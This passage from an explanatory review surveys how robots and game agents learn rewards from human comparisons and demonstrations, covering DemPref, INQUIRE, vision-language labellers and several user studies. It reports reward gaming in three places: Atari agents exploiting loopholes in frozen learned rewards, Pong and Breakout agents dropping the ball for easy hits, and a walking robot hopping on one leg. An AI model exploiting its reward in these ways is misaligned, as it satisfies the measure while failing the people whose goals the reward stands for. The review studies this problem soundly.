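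Unlike Hopper, Atari games are tasks people can perform, so Ibarz and colleagues could test how much demonstrations add. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each of nine games. The agent first learned to imitate the recordings, then improved through the same loop of clips, comparisons and reinforcement learning. In one version, the program generated extra comparisons by pairing early clips of the agent with clips of the expert and marking the expert's as better.

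The scores below come from runs in which a program that knew the true game score answered up to 6,800 comparisons. The "both" column includes the automatic comparisons. The last column gives the scores of an agent that had the same demonstrations and saw the true score at every step.

| Game | Expert's average | Comparisons only | Both | Demonstrations and true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
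| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | no gain from more answers | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Demonstrations helped most in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q*bert. In the first three, an agent has to explore a long way before it scores. Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, because the expert drove badly and the agent began by copying the expert's driving. In Pong, the expert lost by eight points on average, and the agent won by 19 with or without demonstrations.

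Agents trained on both demonstrations and comparisons did better than agents trained by imitation alone in every game except Private Eye, and about 1,000 comparisons were enough for this in seven of the nine games. In Private Eye, adding comparisons made the agent much worse unless the program also generated comparisons from the demonstrations.

When Ibarz and colleagues replaced the program with human contractors, the results were similar in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Between 5% and 10% of the human answers were mistakes. People also tried to coach the agent, which backfired. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game deducts no points for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain more reward by dropping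 the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart.

### Rewards that stop working when the questions stop

A learned reward is only a guess for behaviour that people have not judged. Ibarz and colleagues took reward networks from successful runs, froze them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. Starting with a finished reward did not significantly improve performance in any game. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse because they found loopholes in the learned reward, so the predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed.

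Loopholes in the learned reward tend to close when people keep comparing clips throughout training. Once the agent starts exploiting a loophole, clips of that behavior appear in the comparisons, and people prefer the alternatives. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the comparisons at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless identical rallies.

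So a person has to be available throughout training. In Ibarz and colleagues' human experiments, new clips arrived about every six hours. At that pace, a full run would last over ten days, though the person would spend about nine hours answering.

### Why comparisons cannot supply exploration

In some games, a door might open only after 20 correct moves in a row, with four directions to choose from each time. That gives $4^{20}$ possible sequences, about a trillion. An agent that moves at random for 50 million steps makes 2.5 million attempts and has roughly one chance in 440,000 of opening the door. Until it does, every clip shows it failing. A person comparing two clips can choose the better failure but cannot tell the agent to go through the door, because neither clip shows that.

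A demonstration of the 20 moves solves the problem immediately. The main obstacle to using comparisons instead is that the agent never produces the clips that people would need to compare. A demonstration also conveys far more bits than a comparison, but enough well-chosen comparisons could in principle convey as much.

People can try to lead an agent towards the door by rewarding steps in the right direction. The contractors in the Atari experiments preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring somewhere promising. According to Ibarz and colleagues, these preferences created "reward pits", where the agent kept repeating a fruitless movement because it had earned approval.

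Comparisons do not always have this limitation, because it depends on where the clips come from. If a robot can compute trajectories from a model of the world, as the simulated car did, it can show its owner behaviour it has never tried. In the Atari study's automatic comparisons, one of the two clips was a recording of the expert.

Lee and colleagues tackled exploration without demonstrations. For its first 10,000 steps, their robot ignores the task and earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

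$$r(s) = \log \lVert s - s^k \rVert$$

Here $s^k$ is the $k$-th closest state to $s$ among those already visited, so the reward is high when the robot is far from anything it has seen. People then start by comparing varied clips, instead of clips of an untrained robot moving at random. This approach suits a walking robot in a simulator. It may not get an agent through Montezuma's Revenge, and a kitchen robot that seeks out unfamiliar states could break glassware.

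### Three costs that trade against each other

The number of comparisons a method uses is a poor guide to how much human time it takes. Christiano and colleagues used about a hundred times as many comparisons as some earlier work, but less than ten times as much human time, because people judged short clips instead of whole trajectories. Beyond a certain point, shortening the clips saved no more time, because people needed a moment to understand what they were seeing. The experiments did not measure mental effort, which is distinct from time.

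Demonstrations can save human time overall, even though they take time to give. Ibarz and colleagues count 750 comparisons as an hour of work, so 6,800 take about nine hours. In Q*bert, an agent trained on 84 minutes of demonstrations and 1,133 comparisons, about three hours of work in total, performed better than one trained on 6,800 comparisons alone. Across the games, they found that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach the same performance. These figures leave out the years the expert may have spent getting good at the games.

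Training also takes up the robot's own time. Christiano and colleagues trained each Atari agent for 50 million steps, which would take 39 days at the game's normal speed, but a simulator ran them in about a day for about \$25 of computing. Roughly 5,000 human comparisons cost \$36 at the US minimum wage. At those prices, it made sense to use more simulated time to reduce the number of human comparisons. A physical robot arm can't run faster than real time, and it needs someone to reset the scene and pick up dropped objects.

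Lee and colleagues reduced human and simulated time by reusing old experience. Each time the reward network changed, they recalculated the rewards for everything the robot had done so far, so that the robot could keep learning from that experience. They taught Hopper to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, down from 900 four years earlier, although the researchers again made the comparisons and judged the result themselves. They also used 200 human comparisons to correct a walking robot that had earned the maximum score on its hand-written reward by hopping on one leg.

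Object-handling tasks needed far more comparisons. For six simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button, Lee and colleagues tested budgets from 2,500 to 50,000 comparisons, all answered by a program with access to the true reward. At 750 an hour, 50,000 comparisons would take a person 67 hours. A better interface can speed this up somewhat. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025), people sorted clips into two groups and compared the groups, which yielded 86.7% more preferences than showing one pair at a time. Each extra preference is probably less informative, since clips within a group tend to be similar.

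### Machines that answer in place of people

Most recent attempts to reduce human effort use a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input, to answer some or all of the questions. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025), Google's Gemini model makes all the comparisons between clips of a simulated arm, using only a written description of the task.

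In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) divide the labelling between a small model that needs little compute and a reliable labeller they call an oracle. The small model measures how well each image matches the task description. The oracle can be a person or a large vision-language model.

The system compares each initial label with the reward network's prediction. If the two roughly agree, it keeps the label. If the reward network gives the label a probability below one in a thousand, the system treats the label as wrong and reverses it. It sends some of the cases in between to the oracle, up to a quarter of each batch.

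On eight simulated manipulation tasks, this matched PEBBLE with 50% to 80% fewer oracle answers. A small labelling model already tuned on one task carried over to a related one, where the system needed as few as 2,500 oracle answers, compared with PEBBLE's 25,000. Without any oracle answers, the small models failed to teach the tasks. Opening a drawer still took thousands of answers, nearly a decade after 900 were enough for a backflip, so the tasks have grown harder about as fast as the methods have improved. The method saves people's time, but Ghosh and colleagues report that a large model took about five seconds per answer, which is no faster than a person.

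*Evaluating VLMs' Spatial Reasoning Over Robot Motion* (2026) tested whether vision-language models could pick the robot path that matched a user's description. The better of two widely used models was right 71.4% of the time overall, and 63.9% when the description concerned the style of the path, such as "zigzag". Newer models may well do better, and training on a few examples raised the accuracy of small models by 10 to 57 percentage points.

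A machine judge that picks the better of two clips 71.4% of the time, with random errors, provides 0.14 bits of information per answer. By the same calculation, the human contractors in the Atari study, who erred 5% to 10% of the time, would provide between 0.53 and 0.71 bits. Four or five machine answers would therefore provide about as much information as one human answer, which is worthwhile if machine answers are cheap.

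However, the errors are concentrated in pairs of clips that look alike. *PRIMT* (2025) checked model answers against those of human experts and found that accuracy generally rose with the visible difference between the clips. Asking again doesn't remove these errors. Active querying may make the problem worse, because the pairs that remain uncertain as the reward network improves are likely to be the subtle ones.

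One response is to limit the damage that a wrong answer can do. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, give the robot a reward of 1 for completing the task, and use a small model's comparisons only for guidance along the way. The comparisons train a score $\Phi(s)$ for how close a state $s$ looks to the goal. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

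$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the robot discounts each later step. Over a whole trajectory, each state's score enters once with a plus and once with a minus, and the two cancel. With the final state's score fixed at zero, all that remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, the score of the starting state, which is the same whatever the robot does. Wrong answers can send it exploring in the wrong direction and waste its time, but they cannot change which behaviour is best.

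That protection depends on someone supplying a correct signal for task completion, and it also prevents the comparisons from teaching any preference about how to do the task. More generally, a model that sees only a task description lacks whatever the owner left out of it. If the description says to deliver a parcel, the model has no information that this owner cares about the grass. Machine answers can replace human labour on tasks where everyone would agree which clip is better, but they are a poor substitute when the goal is to teach the robot one person's taste.

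### Human comparisons on a physical arm

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, kept people as the judges and worked with a real robot arm. The arm's tasks were putting a cube in a bowl, folding shorts, moving toast to a plate with a spatula, and setting a table. They argue that a single overall comparison is ambiguous in long tasks like these, because one attempt may be faster and the other more careful. So people watch two complete attempts, describe in their own words the qualities that matter, and say which attempt is better on each. One network learns to score attempts on all of these qualities, taking the quality's name as an input.

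Across the four real tasks and two simulated ones, this did 38 percentage points better than methods that used only a success signal or a single overall comparison. Each pair takes several answers instead of one, so people can express more but don't necessarily save time. Keeping the qualities separate also let the robot learn a combination that no recording showed. In one simulated task, the recordings showed it placing a nut quickly on the left peg or slowly on the right one, and it learned to place the nut quickly on the right, as the researchers wanted.

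Torne and colleagues rejected the reinforcement learning common in simulators because it needs too much robot time. Instead, they trained a policy to reproduce recorded attempts given the scores each one received, then gave it high scores as input. The first comparisons are between attempts in an initial set of recordings, which they also call demonstration data, so the arm already has examples of roughly what to do before anyone answers a question.

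## A household robot arm: demonstrations first, comparisons second

A household robot arm could learn roughly what its owner wants from one or two demonstrations, then use comparisons to work out the details. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) presents a method called DemPref that works this way, and Bıyık and colleagues later extended it.

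They argue that each kind of data makes up for the other's weakness. A demonstration carries information about every feature at once, but people often demonstrate badly. Comparisons are more accurate, but a robot that starts without an estimate of the weights needs many comparisons to get them even roughly right.

The main test robot was Fetch, a wheeled robot with a seven-jointed arm. It had to bring its gripper close to a goal while keeping it low over the table and away from a block. The reward had three features: the gripper's average distance from the goal, its average height and its average distance from the block.

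### From a demonstration to a starting belief

Before it has any data, DemPref treats all weight vectors of length one or less as equally likely. After $L$ demonstrations its belief is

$$b^0(\omega) \propto \exp\Big(\beta^D\, \omega \cdot \sum_{i=1}^{L} \Phi(\xi_i^D)\Big)$$

where $\beta^D$ is the assumed reliability of the demonstrator. The formula adds up the feature totals of the demonstrations and favours weights that would give those totals a high score. Suppose the totals from one demonstration form a vector of length 50, and $\beta^D$ has its default value of 0.02. A weight vector of length one that points the same way becomes about seven times as likely as one that points the opposite way. Three similar demonstrations raise that ratio to about 400, whether or not they were any good.

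The robot then samples weights from this belief and generates comparison queries using the volume-removal rule from the driving simulation. Because the belief already favours one region, the robot can use its queries mainly to distinguish between the weights within it.

Palan and colleagues also tried keeping the demonstration as a third option in each query. The person ranks all three trajectories, and the winner replaces the demonstration in the next query. Ranking three options taught the robot as much as picking the best of five. This is consistent with the most information each answer can give, which is 2.6 bits for a ranking of three, with its six possible orders, and 2.3 bits for a choice among five.

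### How many comparisons one demonstration saves

In the driving simulation, one demonstration and ten comparisons brought the robot as close to the true weights as 30 comparisons alone. The same combination matched 35 comparisons in a lunar-landing game and 20 on a simulated Fetch arm, so the demonstration replaced between 10 and 25 comparisons.

These savings may be larger than a real owner would see. The demonstrations came from a program that knew the true reward, and the comparisons came from volume removal, which can waste questions. More demonstrations did not always help. On the Fetch arm, three demonstrations did worse than one, which Palan and colleagues attributed to poor demonstrations skewing the starting belief. Even good demonstrations can leave a feature undetermined, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) addresses this problem with targeted comparisons.

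### Fifteen people teach a Fetch arm

For the test on the physical robot, Palan and colleagues recruited 15 people, six of whom had some robotics experience. Each person taught the arm in two ways. For IRL alone, they steered it through five demonstrations with a keyboard. For DemPref, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparison queries. The researchers chose these amounts because, in tests with a simulated person, both methods came about equally close to the true weights.

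The robot then practised in simulation with each learned reward. Participants watched the real arm perform three runs for each method, in layouts different from the one they had used to teach it. They judged that the arm did the task better when taught with DemPref, and they preferred to use DemPref in future (p = 0.0201 for each).

Many of the arms taught by IRL never tried to reach the goal. In several cases, IRL had put too much weight on avoiding the block. One test layout had the block closer to the robot, so moving towards the goal lost more reward than reaching it would earn. The researchers expect that IRL would have done better with more varied training layouts, so part of DemPref's lead may come from the narrow range of layouts used in training.

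Some of DemPref's lead probably also comes from people demonstrating badly. The two methods performed about equally with simulated people, and many real participants struggled with the keyboard. Even so, participants did not rate DemPref as significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). The robot took about 45 seconds to compute each query, for a total wait of 11 minutes, and one participant found the queries hard to understand.

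Nobody in this study taught the arm with comparisons alone. The evidence that a demonstration improves on comparisons alone comes entirely from simulated people.

### A question that teaches nothing

Volume removal favours queries whose two answers seem equally likely to the robot. This can happen when half of the candidate owners would firmly prefer one option and half the other, in which case the robot learns from the answer. It can also happen when every candidate owner would choose at random, in which case the answer teaches the robot nothing.

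Suppose a household arm is carrying a cup and has four equally likely candidates for its owner's weights. It could ask about any of these pairs of paths:

| Pair of paths | Chance of picking the first path, under each candidate | Expected volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Almost identical | 0.52, 0.52, 0.48, 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.001 bits |
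| Clearly different, candidates split evenly | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.71 bits |
| Clearly different, candidates split three to one | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.56 bits |

Volume removal gives the first three pairs the same score, and it ranks the identical pair above the last one, which provides more than half a bit of information. Information gain avoids this by subtracting the owner's uncertainty about which path to pick. That uncertainty is one bit when the owner chooses between the paths at random, but 0.29 bits when the owner picks one path 95% of the time.

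Earlier experiments with volume removal still worked. *Asking Easy Questions* attributes this to the imperfect search for the best query, which can return a query more informative than a pair of identical trajectories. A better search could therefore have made the robot's questions less informative.

Letting people answer "about equal" partly fixes the problem. In Bıyık and colleagues' model of this answer, someone shown two identical paths says "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each path 27% of the time. Because the three answers are not equally likely, the identical pair scores 0.64 under volume removal, slightly below the maximum of 0.67. It is no longer the best query, but its score is still far too high.

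### Easier questions and faster learning

*Asking Easy Questions* compared the two rules on four simulated tasks, each with 100 randomly chosen reward functions. Learning was faster with information gain on all four tasks, whether or not "about equal" was an allowed answer. The simulated people also gave fewer wrong answers to its queries, especially the early ones.

The researchers then tested real people, 15 on two of the simulations (driving and tossing an object into a basket) and 12 on the physical Fetch arm. Each person answered 15 queries from each rule in a mixed order, without knowing which rule had produced each one. They rated the information-gain queries as easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). In the two simulations, they were also less likely to say they could not tell the options in these queries apart.

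At the end, participants in the simulation studies saw the best trajectory under each learned reward, and they significantly preferred the trajectory from the reward learned with information gain (p < 0.05). The researchers left the Fetch arm out of this test because computing its best trajectory took too long. Participants had also ranked the features by importance before they began, to encourage consistent answers, so an owner at home would probably answer less consistently.

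An easy question can still confuse the person answering it. *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) argues that questions that are informative for the robot may seem arbitrary and misleading to people. For example, suppose a robot has already learned how close to pass to the block and now asks only about height. If both runs it shows pass too close, its owner may conclude that it has learned nothing.

### When to stop asking

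Each answer takes up some of the owner's time, so DemPref gives every query $Q$ a cost $c(Q)$ and looks for the query with the highest net value:

$$\max_{Q}\ \big(\text{information gain}(Q) - c(Q)\big)$$

The robot stops asking questions when even the best query has a negative net value. To calculate that value, the designer has to decide how many bits of information a minute of the owner's time is worth.

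Suppose the delivery robot from earlier, whose owners sometimes make mistakes, asks a question only if it expects to gain more than 0.2 bits of information from the answer. It would ask about the 7-minute street. If the owner answered "grass", it would then stop, because it would expect to gain only 0.12 bits from asking about the 9-minute street. It would still consider two weights almost equally likely, and it would have continued if it could have asked about the short cut across 200 metres of grass. A robot can therefore stop while it is still unsure what its owner wants, because none of the questions it can ask is informative enough.

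Bıyık and colleagues give a proof that stopping at this point is optimal. It relies on the claim that several answers together cannot be worth more than the sum of what each is worth now. This is true if the robot fixes its questions in advance, but it can fail slightly if the robot chooses each question after hearing the last answer. If owners never make mistakes, a question about either unusual street is worth 0.92 bits at the start. If the effort of answering each question is counted as 0.93 bits, then under the rule, the robot would ask nothing. But if it asked about the 7-minute street, and then about the 9-minute street only if the answer was "grass", it would gain 1.58 bits for an average effort of 1.55 bits. The difference is small, so the rule is still sensible, but it is only approximately optimal.

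The same difficulty affects any claim that choosing the best next question each time leads to the best series. *Asking Easy Questions* offered a guarantee that a series chosen this way would be nearly as informative as the ideal one. In the later paper, Bıyık and colleagues say that information gain has no such guarantee because it is not *adaptive submodular*, meaning that an answer can make a later question more valuable.

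### Why the demonstration comes first

Bıyık and colleagues also prove a result about order. If the robot collects the demonstrations first and then chooses its queries, it gains at least as much information as it would by asking the same number of queries first. The reasoning has two steps:

- The demonstration is the same whenever the person gives it, because the robot has no influence over it.
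- The queries improve when the robot can take the demonstration into account in choosing them.

Suppose a faultless owner will demonstrate a delivery in the 7-minute street, and the robot may ask one comparison query. If the demonstration comes first and the owner crosses the grass, the robot can ask about the 9-minute street and identify the weight exactly, gaining the full 1.58 bits in total. If the query comes first, the two unusual streets look equally good to ask about. A robot that asks about the 7-minute street will then learn nothing new from the demonstration and end with 0.92 bits.

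The proof assumes that people demonstrate according to the noisily rational formula, and that their answers depend only on their weights and the query. It therefore leaves out tiredness and anything people learn about the task by answering questions. It is also incomplete for a series of queries, because choosing the best next query after the demonstration is certain to beat any other single query, but not necessarily any other series.

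The most important assumption is that the demonstration is passive, meaning the robot doesn't choose where or when it happens. The result therefore concerns who picks the situation, not the kind of answer the person gives. If the robot could choose the situation for a demonstration, it might do better to ask a few questions first and request a demonstration where it would be most informative.

In simulations, the order mattered much less than having a demonstration at all. Bıyık and colleagues gave the robot one demonstration either before or after up to 15 comparisons, on four tasks with 100 random rewards each. Putting the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better, while leaving it out was clearly worse, especially with few comparisons.

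### Learning from both at once

DemPref keeps what it learned from the demonstration, because the demonstration remains one factor in the belief however many answers follow. By contrast, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, warn that a neural network trained first on demonstrations and then on comparisons may lose information that only the demonstrations contained. Their method, LEOPARD, trains on both kinds of data together.

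LEOPARD turns every piece of feedback into a ranking. It ranks a good demonstration above everything the robot has done in training, and a failed demonstration below it. The probability of choosing a trajectory $\tau$ over those ranked below it is

$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(\tau))}{\exp(\beta R(\tau)) + \sum_{\tau' \text{ below } \tau} \exp(\beta R(\tau'))}$$

This is the formula for demonstrations with the sum limited to trajectories the robot has on record, which makes it practical to compute. With limited feedback, LEOPARD did better than training on demonstrations first and comparisons second. But programs supplied all the feedback, and their demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward. A robot learning from a human may come to outperform them, as the Pong agent did in the Atari study. Ranking the human's demonstration above the robot's own behaviour would then teach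 the robot to prefer the worse performance.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) instead ranks demonstrations above random behaviour. That ranking is more likely to stay true, but it is less informative, since most sensible rewards favour a competent run over a random one. *MAVRL* gives each kind of feedback its own probability formula, rather than converting everything into rankings, and fits one reward to all of them. One kind is the *stop*, where a person interrupts the robot once its behaviour has become bad enough. In simulated tasks, the combined estimates were better than those from any single kind of feedback, and the resulting behaviour was more robust to changes in the environment.

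Mixing kinds of feedback does not help a robot that lacks a feature its owner cares about. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) tested DemPref on 500 simulated people, who each gave one demonstration and ten comparisons. When the robot was missing one of the three relevant features, its performance got worse as it received more answers, because it fitted them using only the two features it had. Similarly, a delivery robot with no feature for grass would assign a higher probability to its owner liking slow deliveries each time the owner turned down a short cut across grass.

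### Paying for a demonstration

DemPref's designers decide in advance how many demonstrations to collect. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) lets the robot decide at every step what kind of feedback to request. It can ask for a demonstration, a comparison, a correction to a trajectory it has just performed, or a yes-or-no judgment of a trajectory. For each kind, the robot finds the query with the highest expected information gain and adjusts that gain for the effort the query requires. It then asks the query with the highest adjusted gain.

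When all four kinds of feedback took the same effort, the robot usually behaved much as DemPref would. In the three simulated tasks that allowed demonstrations, it asked for one first and then switched to comparisons, with an occasional further demonstration in the lunar-landing task. In the fourth task, which did not allow demonstrations, it began with 14 to 18 corrections before switching to comparisons. Nobody had programmed this order, which arose because a demonstration was most useful when the robot had the least information.

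A robot also learns more from a demonstration in a new situation. Fitzgerald and colleagues ran one set of tests in which all 20 queries had to start from the same state. A good demonstrator does nearly the same thing every time from the same starting point, so repeated demonstrations taught the robot very little. INQUIRE's lead over DemPref and over robots limited to one kind of feedback was clearest in these tests. The version of DemPref they used always collected three demonstrations and then chose comparisons by volume removal, so it was not the strongest possible baseline.

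To account for human effort, INQUIRE assigned an effort score of 20 to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a comparison and 5 to a verdict. The robot then asked for more verdicts. However, INQUIRE divides each query's information gain by the logarithm of its score, which understates the differences in effort. A demonstration has twice the effort score of a comparison, but it needs only 1.3 times as much information to be chosen.

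In the first example, the street with three routes, dividing information by effort and dividing it by the logarithm of effort lead to different choices. A faultless demonstration gives 1.58 bits and the best comparison gives 0.92. Dividing by the logarithm favours the demonstration, 0.53 to 0.40, while dividing by effort itself favours the comparison, 0.092 to 0.079. Comparisons do take less effort here, because the robot needs 1.67 of them on average to identify the weight, for a total effort of 16.7 against 20 for a demonstration. The logarithm also makes the choice depend on the unit of effort. If every effort value is multiplied by ten, a demonstration needs to give only 1.15 times as much information as a comparison to be chosen, down from 1.3 times, though the actual effort is the same.

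The choice also depends on how the robot represents the reward. Callaghan (2023), in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, compared rewards based only on the relative weights of features with rewards that can also include a target value, such as an ideal height for the gripper. In simulation, the form of the reward changed how often the robot asked for each kind of feedback.

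The choice depends above all on how well people demonstrate. INQUIRE uses the same reliability, $\beta = 20$, for every kind of feedback, so it does not account for a person who struggles with the controls. Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE only on simulated teachers. They did not measure anyone's effort, and they offer their costs as an example of how a designer might set them.

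## A kitchen robot arm: the effort of teaching by hand and by answering

INQUIRE's effort scores were only illustrative. In 2026, however, three researchers at MIT published two studies in which people rated the effort of teaching a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee across a cluttered table. Participants guided the arm by hand in one study and answered comparison queries in the other.

### Indifference or inattention

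A person guiding the arm has to keep the mug upright and low over the table while keeping it away from a laptop and anyone nearby. It is hard to attend to all of that at once. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who concentrates on the mug and passes the laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell whether this person doesn't mind the distance or just wasn't watching it. Ordinary IRL treats the inconsistency as indifference, so the robot later carries coffee uncomfortably close to the laptop.

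To model this, the researchers give the noisily rational demonstrator a separate reliability $\beta_i$ for each feature, which stands for how much attention the person pays to it:

$$P(\xi \mid \omega, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\omega_i\,\Phi_i(\xi)\Big)$$

The attention $\beta_i$ and the weight $\omega_i$ appear only as a product. Someone who doesn't care about the laptop ($\omega_i = 0$) will therefore demonstrate in the same way as someone who cares but isn't paying attention ($\beta_i = 0$), and the robot can't distinguish them by watching more demonstrations of the same kind.

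The robot can detect when it needs to ask about a feature, because features that people attend to usually vary little from one demonstration to the next. Suppose that in five demonstrations the mug travels 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 cm above the table and passes the laptop at 15, 20, 25, 40 and 50 cm. The variance is 0.5 for height and 212.5 for distance from the laptop. To give the robot a basis for judging whether 212.5 is high for that feature, Merker and colleagues simulate demonstrators who attend to each possible subset of the features. Suppose a variance that large is nine times as common among those who ignore the laptop as among those who attend to it. If the robot started with both possibilities equally likely, it now estimates a 90% chance that the person neglected the laptop.

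This works less well when the surroundings determine how much a feature varies. If the laptop is always in a far corner, its distance from the mug will hardly change, whether or not anyone is paying attention to that distance. Features can also vary together, but the calculation treats their variances as independent.

Features that don't matter to the task also vary a lot, and asking about them would waste people's time. A large language model therefore removes any feature that a typical person would not consider necessary. In one test, it had to recognise that the coffee's distance from an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker was irrelevant. The filter reduces the number of questions, but the robot would never ask about an atypical concern, such as an owner's worry about a particular bowl that belonged to a grandparent.

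### Twelve people demonstrate again

Once it identifies a neglected feature, the robot names it and requests new demonstrations that focus on it. The robot then assumes that the person attended to that feature in the new demonstrations and to the other features in the old ones. Without this assumption, a new demonstration that gives the laptop plenty of room but lets the mug tilt would count as evidence that tilting is fine.

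In simulation, the robot learned better from up to five of these targeted demonstrations than from demonstrations about features chosen at random. The simulated people ignored everything except the feature the robot had named, which real people may not do.

The researchers then recruited 12 people to guide a real Franka arm. All of them knew the four goals: keep the mug upright, keep it low, and keep it away from electronics and from people. The robot started with demonstrations that neglected either the laptop or the person. It requested three new ones in each of these ways:

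- with no guidance
- after performing the task as it currently understood it
- after saying which feature it was uncertain about

The researchers scored each learned reward by checking its highest-ranked trajectories against the true reward. On their scale, the best and worst test trajectories are one point apart. Naming the feature raised the score by 0.021 on average. Demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018, and those given after watching the robot lowered it by 0.016.

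The differences are statistically significant but small, and much of the benefit came from the weighting. When the researchers analysed the demonstrations from the named-feature condition without the weighting, the score fell by 0.017. When they applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. But the weighting is well justified only in the named-feature condition, because in the others the robot has no information about what people were attending to. People who had watched the robot perform often misidentified what it had got wrong.

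The instruction to focus on the laptop was also ambiguous. Some participants tried to show a safe working distance and brought the mug closer than they had without the instruction, while others kept it as far away as possible. The average distance barely changed. In the task about keeping away from a person, the spread between participants was more than four times as large as in unguided demonstrations.

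Naming the feature did not make demonstrating measurably easier. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated their workload at an average of 28.1 without guidance, 28.3 after watching the robot and 25.6 when the robot named the feature, and the differences were not significant. They still had to move the same arm through the same task. One participant found that knowing exactly what confused the robot made them think harder about how to correct it. Five of the 12 preferred hearing the feature named, five preferred watching the robot first, and two preferred no guidance.

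### Keep, forget and discount

*Asking Smarter Questions*, by the same researchers, identifies neglected features in the same way but then uses comparison queries. The robot supplies both behaviours in each comparison, so the person no longer has to work out what a good demonstration about the laptop would look like.

DemPref starts from a belief based on demonstrations, which is a problem here. If the person ignored the laptop, some of their paths may have passed close to it by chance, and the robot may have inferred that they prefer paths near it. It will then use its first queries to correct that mistake.

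Suppose the demonstrations lead the robot to assign 95% probability to the wrong answer, and each comparison result is nine times as likely under the right answer as under the wrong one. Two comparisons then raise the probability of the right answer from 5% to 81%. If the robot had ignored the demonstrations on this point and started at 50%, one comparison would have raised it to 90%.

The researchers approximate the robot's belief about the weights with a bell curve, then edit the curve separately for three groups of features. *Precision*, one divided by the variance, measures how confident the robot is.

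| Group of features | Centre of the belief | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Unchanged from the demonstrations | Unchanged |
| Neglected | Zero | Zero, so the robot has no opinion |
| Irrelevant | Zero | Up to the typical precision of the well-taught features |

For irrelevant features, the precision depends on how consistently a language model labels them irrelevant. The researchers ask it about each feature ten times. If it labels a feature irrelevant nine times, they set the precision to 90% of the median for the well-taught features. The robot therefore treats the feature as irrelevant, but enough answers from the person teaching it could still change its estimate.

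After these edits, nearly all of the robot's uncertainty is about the neglected features, so the ordinary information-gain rule chooses queries about them.

With each query, the robot can also explain which feature it is uncertain about and ask the person to focus on that feature. It then interprets the answer as if the person had ignored everything else. If the query is about distance from the laptop and someone picks the closer path because it keeps the mug upright, the robot would wrongly conclude that they don't mind coffee near the laptop.

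### Faster learning from few questions

In simulation, the researchers compared this method with a standard one that also chooses queries by information gain but keeps the whole belief from the demonstrations. They used two scenes, one with a coffee mug and one with a pointed utensil near a stove, and varied which one or two features the demonstrator had neglected. Across all 20 combinations, editing the belief gave a reward score 13.0% higher than the standard method's after five queries and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest lead was 30.8%, after four queries in the stove scene, when the demonstrator had neglected both the distance to a person and the direction the utensil pointed.

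Discounting irrelevant features accounted for some of the gain. A version that did only this beat the standard method but did worse than the full method, so forgetting what the demonstrations implied about neglected features also helped. Forgetting is harmful when the robot wrongly identifies a feature as neglected, because it then discards good information and has to ask for it again.

Explanations helped at first in simulation, but when the demonstrator had neglected only one feature, performance peaked after a few queries and then declined. The robot limits the length of its weight vector to one, so a larger weight on one feature leaves less for the others. If the laptop's weight reaches 0.9, for example, the other weights together can have a length of at most 0.44. The robot can't learn from answers about the laptop alone how much the laptop should matter relative to keeping the mug upright.

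In the user study, 12 people answered queries about the coffee task under four conditions: with and without the edited belief, and with and without explanations. In each condition, they answered ten queries about a robot that had learned too little about the laptop and ten about one that had learned too little about the person. Both the edited belief and the explanations improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and the two together worked better than either alone. The decline seen in simulation did not cancel out the benefit of explanations within ten queries.

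Participants also found queries with explanations easier to answer (p = 0.002). Some disliked being told to focus on one feature, though. One participant was unsure how much priority to give it over the others, and another preferred to weigh all the features.

The study tested the queries under favourable conditions. The robot always had the correct list of neglected features, so it never had to work from a mistaken one. A program produced the poor initial demonstrations, and participants answered according to goals the researchers had given them. The results therefore show how well people can convey goals they have been given, which is easier than deciding what they want in their own kitchen.

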